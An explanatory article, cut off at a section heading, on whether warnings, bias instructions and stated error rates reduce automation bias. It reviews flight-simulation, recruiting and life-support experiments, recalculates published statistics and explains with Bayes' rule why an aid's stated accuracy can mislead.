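# Do warnings about automation bias and stated error rates stop people from accepting wrong advice?

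## What automation bias is and what a warning could change

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an aid's output instead of checking for oneself. An aid is any system that monitors, advises or answers, such as a cockpit alert, a program that suggests a diagnosis, or a chatbot. The term came from 1990s research on aircraft cockpits, where pilots had automated monitors and also the instruments to check them against. Most aids are right most of the time, so relying on them is usually sensible. The bias causes harm when the aid is wrong and the person accepts its output despite having the means to discover the error.

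Suppose an operator looks after a pump that has a temperature gauge and a warning light for overheating. A faulty sensor turns the light on while the gauge shows a temperature well within the normal range. The operator shuts the pump down and stops production for an hour. This is a commission error, which means following an aid's wrong advice although other available information contradicts it. A week later the pump overheats and the gauge shows it, but the light stays off. The operator has got out of the habit of reading the gauge and does nothing, so the pump burns out. This is an omission error, which means missing a problem because the aid did not report it.

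Both definitions depend on the operator having a gauge. Without one, an operator who obeys a false alarm has made a reasonable decision that turned out to be wrong, and is not necessarily biased.

An employer who wants fewer such errors can broadly modify either the environment or the decision maker. Soll, Milkman and Payne (2015) use these terms in *A User's Guide to Debiasing*, building on a distinction by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff. Modifying the environment might mean wiring the light to the gauge so that it cannot come on while the needle is in the normal range, which takes an engineer and a budget. Modifying the decision maker may take only a sentence on a sticker, which probably explains much of that approach's appeal.

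### Three messages

The employer could use the sticker to give a bias instruction, which tells operators that people tend to over-rely on aids and which errors follow. It might read: "People who work with warning lights tend to stop reading the gauge. They shut down pumps that are running normally, and they miss overheating when the light stays dark."

A general warning, such as "The warning light can make mistakes," is a statement that the aid can be wrong, with no indication of how often or where.

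An error-rate disclosure gives a frequency, either of wrong output or of right output: "One alarm in ten is false."

That last number has to be chosen carefully, because one light has several error rates. Say the pump runs for 10,000 hours and overheats in 100 of them. The light comes on in 90 of those 100 hours and stays off in the other 10. It also comes on in 10 hours when nothing is wrong. The manufacturer could truthfully report that the light is right 99.8% of the time (20 errors in 10,000 hours), that one alarm in ten is false, or that the light misses one in ten hours of overheating. An operator who has just seen the light come on needs the false-alarm figure, and the 99.8% is almost no use to them.

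The messages also differ in subject, since a bias instruction is about the operator, while the general warning and the error rate are about the light. An operator who has already experienced a false alarm learns nothing from being told that the light "can make mistakes". The error rate is informative, but it can make operators rely on the light either more or less. Someone told that one alarm in ten is false may reasonably conclude that obeying every alarm without checking the gauge will be right nine times in ten.

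Employers often add an order, such as "Check the gauge before you shut down." The order tells people what to do, which none of the three messages does by itself. If a test combines the order with a warning and behaviour improves, the experimenter cannot tell whether the order or the warning caused the improvement.

### From the message to the decision

For a warning sticker to lead to a better decision, the operator has to complete six steps: notice the message, believe it, remember it when the light comes on, check the gauge, recognise that the light is wrong, and change the decision. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) uses a coarser division, separating doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it.

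Noticing is easy on the first day. By the hundredth shift the sticker has become part of the panel.

People accept more easily that a light can fail than that they themselves tend to stop reading the gauge. Soll and colleagues point out that people have a blind spot for their own biases, even when they detect the same biases in others. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) likewise describes people as generally unaware of how biased they are. Operators can therefore agree with an instruction about bias and still assume it applies to colleagues rather than to themselves.

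The operator then has to remember the message weeks after reading it, while an alarm is sounding. Fatigue, distraction and time pressure weaken people's ability to monitor their own judgments. Lessons also fade. Soll and colleagues report that people can apply statistical principles learned in the laboratory to new domains, but that this transfer tends to wear off within weeks. Longer training has done better. Sellier et al. (2019) trained people against confirmation bias (the habit of favouring evidence for what one already thinks) and later measured the bias, without their knowledge, through their solutions to a written case. Trained participants were 29% less likely than untrained ones to choose the inferior solution that confirmed the initial hypothesis. But their training used games that gave them feedback on their own errors, so the result is poor evidence that a warning sticker would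 work.

Checking takes effort and rarely brings a benefit. Soll and colleagues suggest that when people know the right rule but fail to apply it, the cause may be inattention or laziness, but it may also be a reasonable adaptation to an environment that doesn't reward the effort. If nine in ten alarms are genuine, nine in ten checks of the gauge confirm what the light already indicated. The operator learns from experience that checking is a waste of time, and that daily experience works against a warning sticker.

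To recognise the error, the operator must know the gauge's normal range and why a disagreement between the two instruments counts against the light. Warnings about automation bias don't provide this knowledge. Even an operator who sees the discrepancy may shut the pump down, because a supervisor would forgive a needless stop more readily than a burnt-out pump.

For a warning to work, the operator must notice it, believe it, remember it, check the advice, recognise the error and act. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones did, all six succeed about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). The wording of the warning directly affects the first three steps. Even if those three steps always succeeded, the whole chain would succeed only about 51% of the time (0.8³). These probabilities are invented, but whatever the real ones are, better wording cannot raise the overall success rate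 above the operator's chance of completing the last three steps.

### What psychologists learned from warning people

Correcting for automation bias is a special case of the older problem of correcting for any bias. In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke set out what a person needs in order to do this: awareness of the bias, motivation to correct it, knowledge of its direction and size, and the ability to adjust the response. Yang, Arai and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People*, use these conditions to explain why a company's training did not change its employees' choices. The employees took a word-association test of unconscious gender bias, saw their own results and attended a lecture course on managing stereotypes. Their attitudes improved, but they chose women as mentors no more often than before. On this reading,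 the programme gave them awareness and motivation but did not teach them how to adjust.

The explanation fits, but Yang and colleagues' own experiment supports it less. They gave some of their 99 participants specific guidance on judging people more fairly, and gave the others only figures on how unequally they had judged men and women or other groups. Bias fell by similar amounts in both groups, and the difference between them was not significant. The experiment therefore doesn't show that guidance works better, though a trial of that size could easily miss a modest advantage.

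Wilson and Brekke also surveyed studies in which experimenters forewarned people about a biasing influence. In the passages that Econlib's *overcoming bias* (2010) reproduces, forewarning sometimes removed the bias, sometimes led people to correct too little or too much, and sometimes changed nothing. Their main example of correcting too much concerns priming, in which an idea that happens to be on someone's mind affects their next judgment. People with kindness on their minds usually rate a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would. Once they realised that the idea was there for an arbitrary reason, they knew the direction of the bias but had to guess its size, and they rated the stranger as less kind than they normally would.

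Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke (2002), in *Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem*, trace the difficulty to the fact that people see their judgments but seldom the process that produced them. They imagine a law partner who takes an instant dislike to a young African-American applicant, argues against hiring him, and then wonders whether his race influenced her. She has nothing to check her impression against. The pump operator is better off, because the operator can look at the gauge instead of estimating a bias and subtracting it. When checking is impossible or too laborious, the direction and size of the bias matter more, and a person who has read a warning can only guess how much to discount the advice.

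A general warning does not meet the first of the 1994 conditions, awareness of the bias, because it describes the aid's failings and leaves out the user's habits. A bias instruction makes users aware of the bias and tells them that it favours the aid. An error-rate disclosure tells users how often the aid is wrong, but not the magnitude of their bias, which is how far their trust exceeds what the aid deserves.

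Baruch Fischhoff's 1982 chapter *Debiasing* is the usual source for a list of four remedies for bias, ordered from lightest to heaviest. *Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning* (Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2020) summarises them as warning people that bias is possible, describing the direction of the bias, giving people feedback on their own judgments, and training them with extensive coaching. The first is the weakest because it takes the least effort and gives people the least to act on. A general warning about an aid is a remedy of the first kind, and a bias instruction is one of the second. None of the three messages includes feedback, so they don't show operators which alarms they were wrong to obey.

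Fischhoff had seen a warning fail before he wrote the chapter. *A Little Learning* (Fischhoff and Slovic, 1978) reports eight experiments on people's confidence in their own judgments. Participants were almost uniformly overconfident, even when the experimenters had warned them that the tasks were difficult.

Later work mostly supports the order of the list, though information alone also had some effect. Morewedge and colleagues compared computer games that gave players personal feedback and practice with instructional videos. Immediately afterwards, the games had reduced the biases by at least 32% and the videos by at least 19%. Two months or more later, the reductions were at least 24% and 19%, so the videos' effect had lasted. According to Yoon and colleagues, one of these videos lasts half an hour, defines each bias, acts out examples and suggests ways to counter it. The videos' success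 is better evidence for a proper lesson than for a one-line notice, which it supports only weakly.

### Why a test needs right advice as well as wrong

The obvious way to test a warning is to show people wrong advice and count how many accept it. Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance. A fall in over-reliance may only mean that people now follow the aid less often, whether its advice is right or wrong. They would then also reject more correct advice that would have helped them, which is called under-reliance.

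Return to the pump and take 100 alarms, of which 90 are genuine and 10 false. The operator either shuts down or keeps running.

| Operator's response to 100 alarms | False alarms obeyed (of 10) | Genuine alarms ignored (of 90) | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys every alarm | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Ignores three in ten without reading the gauge | 7 | 27 | 66 |
| Ignores every alarm | 0 | 90 | 10 |
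| Reads the gauge and is usually right | 4 | 2 | 94 |

An experiment that used only false alarms would find that ignoring three alarms in ten cuts over-reliance by 30%, and that ignoring all of them eliminates it. But when genuine alarms are included, both habits lead to fewer right decisions than obeying every alarm. They are even worse if a burnt-out pump costs more than an idle hour, because counting right decisions treats the two mistakes as equal.

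Debiasing researchers have more than once found or suspected that an intervention changed people's answers without improving their judgment. Yang and colleagues describe a video course meant to help people detect sexism in judgments. Afterwards people caught more of the sexist judgments but also condemned more of the harmless ones, and the course's evaluators concluded that detection had not really improved. In *Categorical Confidence*, Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein suspected something similar of the few procedures that had reduced overconfidence. Those procedures may have hinted at which way people should move their answers without giving them a better sense of what they knew. A warning about an aid can work the same way, as a hint to follow the aid less.

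Studying omission errors also requires cases in which something goes wrong and the aid gives no alert. Warnings tend to be about the aid's output, and in these cases the user has no output to doubt.

The effect of a warning also depends on how often the aid is wrong. In the table, an operator who ignores three alarms in ten at random makes 24 fewer right decisions out of 100 than one who obeys every alarm. If half the alarms had been false, both operators would have been right about 50 times. Experimenters often make their aids wrong far more often than a working aid would be, because they need enough errors to count. In such a test, a message that merely lowers trust can look harmless or even helpful, but it can make decisions worse when someone attaches it to an aid that is nearly always right.

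## Teaching people about automation bias before a simulated flight

In the late 1990s, the psychologist Linda Skitka described two experiments in *Automation*, a final report to NASA, in which students flew a simple flight simulation with an imperfect automated aid. Every student who had the aid heard beforehand that it could be wrong. In the later experiment, some of them also received instruction about automation bias.

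### Students who knew the aid could be wrong

Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep their aircraft on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map, and another whenever one of four gauges went into the red. Half of the students had only the map and gauges, while the rest also had an automated monitoring aid, a message window that announced each event and recommended a response.

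The eight flights contained 100 events. The aid announced 88 correctly, missed six, and made recommendations that the map or gauges contradicted on the other six. Skitka told the students with the aid that it was not completely reliable, that it could miss events or give faulty information, and that their other instruments were always accurate. The last part made this general warning unusually helpful, because most users of an aid have to work out for themselves which source to believe when two disagree.

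Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong recommendations. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events on which the aid stayed silent, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid.

When Skitka asked the students afterwards how well the aid had performed, they estimated on average that it had announced 81% of events and that 82% of its recommendations had been correct. The true figure was 94% for both. They underestimated the aid, yet most of them still obeyed it when it was wrong, so they had not simply forgotten the warning.

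That is less contradictory than it looks, because someone who believes that an aid is right four times out of five and is busy with a joystick may decide that glancing at the gauges isn't worth the interruption. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, report a similar argument by the psychologists Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon that operators can know full well that a tool is unreliable and still choose to depend on it, especially under a heavy workload, to keep their attention free for other tasks. A general warning would do little for such people, because they have already taken the tool's unreliability into account.

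Students who gave a higher estimate of how often the aid's recommendations were wrong committed fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44). One passage in Skitka's text is worded as if the students who rated the aid most reliable had erred least, but that contradicts the negative correlation, since the measure is a percentage of failures. The cause of the correlation is unclear. Doubtful students may have checked more, or students who checked more may have caught more of the aid's mistakes and so rated it lower.

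The aid was nevertheless worth having. Skitka's averages can be broken down by what the aid did:

| Events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 does not appear in Skitka's text. It is the total minus the other two figures.) Students with the aid gained about 11 events where it was right and lost about six where it failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) concentrated on the losses and said the gap between the two groups should cause alarm about modern cockpit design. A warning that made students disregard the aid altogether would win back the six events but lose the 11.

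### Could verify, must verify, and why people don't

Skitka's next experiment tested several ways of getting people to check. The 144 students formed 48 two-person crews and 48 crews of one. In the two-person crews, the pilot flew and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the instruments and worked through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. There were four flights this time, and the aid again missed six events and gave six wrong recommendations.

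Skitka gave all the crews the general warning that the aid was quite reliable but not always accurate, and that it might fail to notify them of critical events or recommend the wrong action. The crews also heard that the gauges and maps were always accurate. The next part of the training varied between crews.

A third of the crews were told only that they could check the aid's directives against the map and the gauges. This wording, standard in the earlier experiments, permitted checking but didn't require it.

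Another third heard that they "must verify all directives" by checking the same instruments. This is an order.

The remaining third received a bias instruction. Skitka told them of a "tendency in decision makers to over-rely on automated decision aids". She described omission and commission errors and explained how to avoid them by watching the instruments when the aid gave no alert and verifying what it recommended. These crews also received the order to verify every directive.

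Half of the crews in each group also saw the word "Verify" attached to every directive on the screen.

| Training | Wrong directives followed (mean of 6) | Standard deviation | Share followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to check | 3.84 | 1.61 | 64% |
| Order to check | 3.31 | 2.12 | 55% |
| Bias instruction and order to check | 2.59 | 1.72 | 43% |

Skitka concluded that only the bias instruction reduced commission errors. The order alone made no reliable difference, nor did a second crew member or the word on the screen. The word didn't help because it appeared beside right and wrong directives alike and gave no hint about which ones to check. After a few flights, people presumably stopped noticing it.

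Skitka's study had no group without a warning, which limits what we can conclude from the table. The crews in the first row had just heard that the aid could give inappropriate directives, and they still followed nearly two thirds of the inappropriate ones. That is a poor record for a general warning, but unwarned crews might have done even worse.

The other limit concerns the last row. Crews in the bias group received both the lesson about bias and the order to verify, so both may have contributed to the 1.25-error difference between them and the permission group. Comparing the bias group with the crews that received only the order isolates the effect of the lesson. That difference is 0.72 errors out of six, and the evidence that the lesson itself had an effect depends on whether the difference is real.

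### Checking the arithmetic

Skitka reports an F statistic of 12.80 for the effect of training. F compares the differences between group averages with the variation among crews within each group. If training did nothing, F would usually be close to 1, and an experiment of this size would produce a value as high as 12.80 by chance about twice in 100,000 tries. This looks like very strong evidence of an effect.

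The published averages and standard deviations give a much smaller F, about 3.8. The 96 crews were divided into three training groups of 32, with averages of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 and an overall mean of 3.25. The squared distances of the group averages from that mean add up to 0.79. Multiplying by 32 crews and dividing by two (one less than the number of groups) gives 12.6 for the variation between groups. The variation within groups is the average of the three squared standard deviations, 3.35, and 12.6 divided by 3.35 is about 3.8. Chance would produce an F that large about three times in a hundred, so the result still passes the usual threshold of five in a hundred, but not by much.

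Skitka's analysis also included crew size, the screen prompt and the order of the flights, which could legitimately raise F because any variation those factors explain drops out of the denominator. But to reach 12.80, the denominator would have to shrink from 3.35 to just under 1, so the other factors and their combinations would have to explain about three quarters of the variation among crews with the same training. That contradicts Skitka's report that only training had an effect.

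The 12.80 may be a misprint. The variation between groups is 12.6, so someone may have copied the wrong column from the computer's output. The report certainly contains careless errors elsewhere. For the first experiment, Skitka reports that students with the aid were 65% accurate on the six events the aid missed, but they missed an average of 2.44, which gives an accuracy of 59%. For the second, she reports that 51% of participants made at least one omission error, which is impossible given the mean and standard deviation she prints beside it.

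A misprint doesn't explain everything, though. Skitka also compared the groups in pairs with Tukey's test, which requires a larger gap because it makes several comparisons at once. She reports that the bias group made fewer errors than both the permission group and the order group. With the published standard deviations, a gap must be at least about 1.1 errors to pass, so the gap of 1.25 between the bias and permission groups passes but the gap of 0.72 between the bias and order groups does not. If the denominator were as small as an F of 12.80 implies, the threshold would be about 0.6 and both gaps would pass. Her pairwise results are therefore consistent with her F but not with her standard deviations. The standard deviations are probably more reliable, because together with the group averages they reproduce the overall spread of 1.88 she reports separately.

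By those figures, crews that received the lesson and the order followed about a third fewer wrong directives than crews with permission to check, and the difference is probably real. How much the lesson added to the order is uncertain, because the data are compatible with anything from 1.7 fewer errors than crews given only the order to 0.2 more. An experiment would need several times as many crews to settle whether a difference of this size is real.

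Skitka et al. (2000) published the crew experiment in an aviation psychology journal as *Automation bias and errors*. According to the abstract, training about automation bias and its errors reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The abstract also repeats the finding that crews of two did no better than people working alone. It does not mention that the trained crews were also ordered to verify, so someone who reads only the abstract will credit the whole improvement to the training.

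### Right directives and silent failures

Skitka counted commission and omission errors in the crew experiment, but she doesn't report how the crews responded when the aid was right. The lesson could have made those responses worse, because checking takes time. In the previous experiment, a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody reacted. If a lesson had spared those students 1.25 commission errors but led to two fewer correct responses to the 88 events that the aid announced properly, they would have done worse overall. The lesson may not have had this effect on the crews, since a glance at a gauge is quick and people who check properly should still follow good directives.

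Crews made an average of 1.85 omission errors across the six unannounced events. Neither the order nor the lesson reliably changed that number, even though the lesson covered omission errors and how to avoid them.

The two errors take different kinds of effort to avoid. A wrong directive appears at a particular moment and names a particular gauge, so a crew that remembers the lesson only has to check that gauge. A silent failure gives no such cue, and the order to "verify all directives" does not apply because there is no directive to verify. To catch it, a crew has to keep scanning the map and all four gauges for the whole flight as if the aid did not exist, which is the work the aid had relieved them of.

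Alberdi and colleagues add reasons to doubt that a lecture on over-reliance would address the causes of omission errors. They studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms for clinicians. Earlier studies had found the software helpful or harmless on average across clinicians. Alberdi and colleagues found that it reduced some clinicians' mistakes on some cases and increased other clinicians' mistakes on other cases, and that the harm could occur even among clinicians who said they mistrusted the software.

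They suggest several ways this might happen without complacency. A tool that raises many false alarms may leave the reader less time to search the rest of the image. Or a reader who would have recalled a patient over a borderline feature may now wait to see whether the software marks it, and not recall the patient if it doesn't. They accept that complacency also occurs, but object that training and new procedures are the usual response to every such error, whatever caused it.

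Skitka's null result on omission errors still needs some caution. She gives no separate averages for the three training groups. With 32 crews in each group and the spread she reports, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.3 omission errors, so it would most likely have missed the effect of a lesson that prevented half an error per crew.

### Professional pilots

Skitka's participants were students at desktop computers, who may have had no reason to take a red needle seriously. Kathleen Mosier, who worked with Skitka throughout this research, ran a companion experiment with professional pilots at NASA's Ames Research Center, which she and her colleagues published in 2001. Skitka cites it for the finding that automation bias persisted in professional crews. All of Mosier's crews had two members, so her experiment could not show whether a second pilot helps. Skitka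 tested this by comparing one-person and two-person crews, but only with students.

The professionals' errors were expected, because Mosier had introduced the term "automation bias" after watching pilots commit both kinds of error in a simulated flight. The student experiments came later, as replications. Students are thus a fair stand-in for professionals when the question is whether the errors occur, but a worse guide to how much a short lesson would help. Pilots have formed habits, good or bad, over years of using their instruments, and a few sentences before take-off have to compete with those habits. The improvement of 1.25 errors was measured in beginners who heard the lesson, practised for five minutes and began the test straight away.

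### Warning recruiters about a ranking program

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested a warning in an office task. Unlike Skitka, they included a group that received no warning. The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, acted as human resources staff. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to pick five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated how well each applicant fitted the post.

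Kupfer and colleagues built three mistakes into each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. The opening page showed only the ratings and a few keywords. To find the mistakes, participants had to click through to a second level, which listed the applicants' education, experience and abilities. A third level held transcripts of a chatbot's questions about personality, which did not reveal the mistakes.

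The control group read how to navigate the dashboard. The warned group also read how the program computed its ratings, followed by this sentence: "Prior studies have shown that when using similar systems, errors might occur." They were then told that it was essential to verify the assessment against all the relevant information before deciding. This counts as a general warning with an order to check, and it doesn't mention the user's own tendencies. A third group instead read about its legal responsibility. Its instructions cited the article of the EU's data protection regulation that restricts fully automated decisions, required participants to verify the dashboard's assessment, and told them they would have to answer questions about their reasons.

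Warned participants agreed more strongly than the control group that they had checked the dashboard because errors might occur (4.03 against 3.00 on a five-point scale). The warning had a less consistent effect on how they checked. For the first job, they opened more of the detailed second-level pages than the control group, 15.2 on average against 8.3. For the second job, the only reliable differences were at the third level, where they spent about 32 seconds reading transcripts and the control group about 15. The dashboard's mistakes could not be found on those third-level pages.

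Kupfer and colleagues write that the warned group tended to score higher on all their measures of checking. But in their table, warned participants spent 121 seconds on the main second-level pages for the first job, while the control group spent 234. The warned group still spent much less time when the detailed pages are included. They may have read more efficiently or moved on too soon, and reading time alone can't show which.

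The warning did not improve people's choices. Out of five suitable applicants, the warned group picked an average of 4.39 for each job. The control group averaged 4.10 for the first job and 4.46 for the second, and none of the differences was significant. Telling people about their legal responsibility did not change their checking or their choices.

The task was probably too easy to show much. Every group was above four out of five, so a warning had little room to help, as Kupfer and colleagues acknowledge. Participants who checked more at the second level still chose better (correlations from 0.28 to 0.49), but this may be because conscientious or capable participants both check more and choose better. Pushing everyone else to open more pages might therefore not improve their choices.

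Warned participants did rate the quality of their decisions higher, at 4.26 out of five compared with 3.72 in the control group. Two of the four questions behind this rating asked whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the assessments unchecked, so the difference partly repeats their claim to have checked. Even so, an employer who surveyed staff after such a warning would hear that their decisions had improved, although the people they picked would show no sign of it.

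In their review of earlier work, Kupfer and colleagues cite Skitka's crew experiment as showing that people who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify performed better than both the control group and people who were only prompted to verify. The published standard deviations support the comparison with the control group but not the comparison with the prompted group, at least for crews that were only ordered to verify.

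### Did the 2010 verdict go too far?

In 2010 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that automation bias affects beginners and experts, individuals and teams, and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions".

Training did not eliminate commission errors in Skitka's experiment. Crews that had just learned what a commission error was, why people make it and how to avoid it still followed 43% of the wrong directives, even though the same screen showed gauges they knew were accurate. Few settings would favour the lesson more, since real workplaces usually have less trustworthy gauges and a longer gap between the lesson and the mistake. The training had no detectable effect on omission errors.

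The data also don't show that instruction is useless, as readers might take the sentence to mean. A fall from 64% to 43% is worth having if it does no harm elsewhere, and it took the experimenters only a few minutes of talking. But the experimenters also ordered people to check, and the recalculated figures are not enough to say with confidence that the lesson about bias added anything to that order.

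Training can also include practice with an aid that fails. Kupfer and colleagues point to experiments in which trainees experienced the aid's failures during practice and checked it more afterwards, and they suggest that this may change behaviour more than information does. This fits older research on bias, in which feedback on people's own errors tended to help more than a description of the error. Skitka's students had some unplanned experience of this kind, since they flew with a faulty aid for the whole session. But they got no feedback on their mistakes during the flights, so a student who obeyed a wrong directive could easily go on to the next event without learning that it had been wrong.

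## Telling people exactly how reliable the aid is

The students in Skitka's flight simulation knew that the aid could err, but nobody told them how often. In three further studies in the same report, she told students how reliable the aid and the gauges each were, as percentages, and asked which they would follow when the two disagreed. These students read about an emergency and chose what to do, without flying a simulated aircraft.

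### An engine fire, a car and a reactor

Seventy students imagined flying a two-engine airliner, hearing a bang, smelling smoke and finding the plane hard to handle. The flight computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning it off, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student chose which engine to turn off in 18 versions of this scenario. Skitka varied how often the computer was right (50%, 80% or 90% of the time), how often the gauges were right (the same three values) and whether the nearest airport was close or far away.

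She scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students as a group followed each source about half the time. But when one source had the higher percentage, the great majority followed it, whether it was the computer or the gauges. The distance to the airport made no difference.

Suppose the computer is right 80% of the time, the gauges are right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The gauges will be right and the computer wrong in 18% of cases (0.9 × 0.2), and the reverse will happen in 8% (0.8 × 0.1). When they disagree, the gauges are therefore right about 69% of the time (18 out of 26), so the best rule for this problem is to follow the gauges.

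Individual scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33 instead of around zero. Skitka concluded that some people lean towards automation and others towards gauges. A simpler explanation is how students broke ties, since the two sources had equal percentages in six of the 18 choices. Students who always followed the source with the higher percentage would average zero on the other 12. If they also sided with the computer in every tie, they would average 6/18, or 0.33, overall, and if they sided with the gauges, −0.33. A preference that appears only in ties would not make their choices less accurate.

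In the next study, 69 students imagined driving home late at night. For half of them, the car's computer reported that the engine was overheating and told them to stop, while the gauges looked normal. For the other half, the gauges indicated trouble and the computer found none. In the last study, 61 students supervised a nuclear reactor and faced a similar conflict over an emergency shutdown. The average scores were again close to zero, −0.01 for the car and 0.04 for the reactor.

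Students strongly preferred to act, which these averages don't show. They followed the computer 68% of the time when it recommended shutting down the reactor, and the gauges 69% of the time when the gauges pointed to a shutdown (average scores of 0.36 and −0.38). These two tendencies cancel out in the overall average. The averages are still good evidence against a special weakness for computers, because students favoured a shutdown about equally whichever source recommended it.

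Skitka calls this an action bias, since people sometimes acted on the less reliable source. But going by reliability alone makes sense only when acting needlessly and wrongly failing to act are about equally harmful. The drivers preferred to stop in a safe neighbourhood, where a needless stop does little harm, and had no clear preference in a dangerous one. The reactor supervisors leaned most heavily towards a shutdown when wrongly keeping the reactor running could release radioactivity. Assuming overheating was as likely as not beforehand, if an 80% reliable computer reports it and 90% reliable gauges contradict the computer, the chance of overheating is still about 31%, a risk few people would want a supervisor to ignore.

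A preference for action may also explain some of the commission errors in the flight simulation. The aid usually recommended pressing a button when the correct response was to do nothing, and students had little reason to fear pressing it needlessly.

### Not checking, or checking and discounting

Skitka ran these studies to find out why people commit commission errors. People might never look at the gauges, or they might look but give them too little weight because the computer's reading differs. If the second explanation were right, people who had both readings in front of them would still have favoured the computer. They didn't, so she concluded that commission errors come mainly from not looking. She found this encouraging, because it is easier for designers and trainers to get people to look than to change how people weigh what they see.

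The studies support only part of that conclusion. The students were given both readings without having to look for them, each with a percentage beside it, and answered questions to confirm that they had understood them. This shows that people can weigh a computer against a gauge sensibly when they have the facts and nothing else to do. Whether the students who obeyed wrong directives in the simulator had failed to look at the gauges is still unknown, because Skitka did not record where they were looking.

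Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, did record what people checked. Their 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, 42 of them received an automatic diagnosis, while the other 14 had to diagnose the fault themselves. Each reading stayed hidden until a student clicked on it and then appeared for ten seconds, so the experimenters could log which readings each student opened. They told the students with an aid that its reliability was high but not perfect, and explicitly warned them to check a diagnosis before ordering a repair.

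The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Eighteen of the 42 students accepted the wrong diagnosis, although only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault. Seven of those 18 students had not opened all the readings they needed, while the other 11 had opened them all and still ordered the wrong repair.

Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because something didn't fit, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who missed it were still checking the readings but had stopped paying attention to what they saw.

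They tested this with 88 more students by stopping the simulation immediately after the decision and asking what the readings had been. Eleven students had accepted a wrong diagnosis, and five of them had checked everything. Only one of those five could report that the readings contradicted the diagnosis, and he could not clearly explain why he had followed the aid anyway. Three of the other four remembered a nitrogen flow as normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when it had been much lower. All but four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis could recall all the readings they had checked.

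Four people are a small basis for a theory, and they may have read the nitrogen flow correctly but later remembered it as the value the aid's diagnosis implied. Either way, only one of the 11 students knowingly set aside contrary evidence. That fits Skitka's view that people seldom discount the gauges, but it weakens her hope that getting people to look will be enough. People ordered to verify can open every reading and still not notice that one is wrong.

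### What "90% reliable" leaves open

Skitka's students could use their percentages because they only had to compare one number per source for each choice. An aid in practical use has several numbers to consider, as the pump's warning light did.

Suppose an aid inspects 1,000 machine parts, of which 100 are faulty. It catches 90% of the faulty parts and clears 90% of the sound ones.

| | Faulty parts | Sound parts | All parts |
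|---|---|---|---|
| Aid raises an alarm | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Aid stays silent | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The manufacturer can truthfully advertise the aid as 90% accurate, because it is right about 90 of the 100 faulty parts and 810 of the 900 sound ones. But only 90 of its 180 alarms are genuine, so when an inspector hears one, the part has a 50% chance of being faulty. When the aid is silent, the part is sound 98.8% of the time (810 out of 820).

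The manufacturer could not print the 50% on the box, because it depends on how many parts are faulty. If only ten of the 1,000 were faulty, the same aid would raise nine genuine alarms and 99 false ones, so an alarm would be right 8% of the time. If half the parts were faulty, alarms would be right 90% of the time. Someone who knows the local fault rate has to work out this figure for the inspector.

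Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, give a similar example from airport security. A scanner recognises 95% of threats and correctly clears 95% of harmless bags, and 1% of bags contain a threat. An alarm is then right only 16% of the time. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which turns the chance of an alarm given a threat into the chance of a threat given an alarm:

0.95 × 0.01 ÷ (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.16

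People find it hard to judge from an aid's stated error rates how likely its warning is to be right. They often don't know how common threats are, they neglect that number when they do know it, and they confuse the chance that the aid warns when there is a threat with the chance that there is a threat when the aid warns.

Du and colleagues then wrongly conclude that the officer need manually check only 16 of every 100 bags that trigger an alarm. That would work if the officer knew which 16 contained threats. An officer who picked 16 at random would find two or three threats on average and let about 13 through. Since every alarm has the same 16% chance of being a real threat, the officer should check all the bags if a missed threat would do enough harm to justify the checking, and none otherwise.

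People may find the calculation easier with counts than with probabilities. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes an experiment in which Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer gave 48 physicians diagnostic problems and asked how likely a patient with a positive test was to have the disease. The physicians got the answer right in 10% of cases when the information came as probabilities and in 46% when it came as counts of patients. For the inspection aid, a notice might read, "Of every 180 alarms, 90 are false." But more than half of the physicians' answers were still wrong with counts, so it seems safer to give people the finished figure than the numbers needed to calculate it.

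### Three kinds of figure in one experiment

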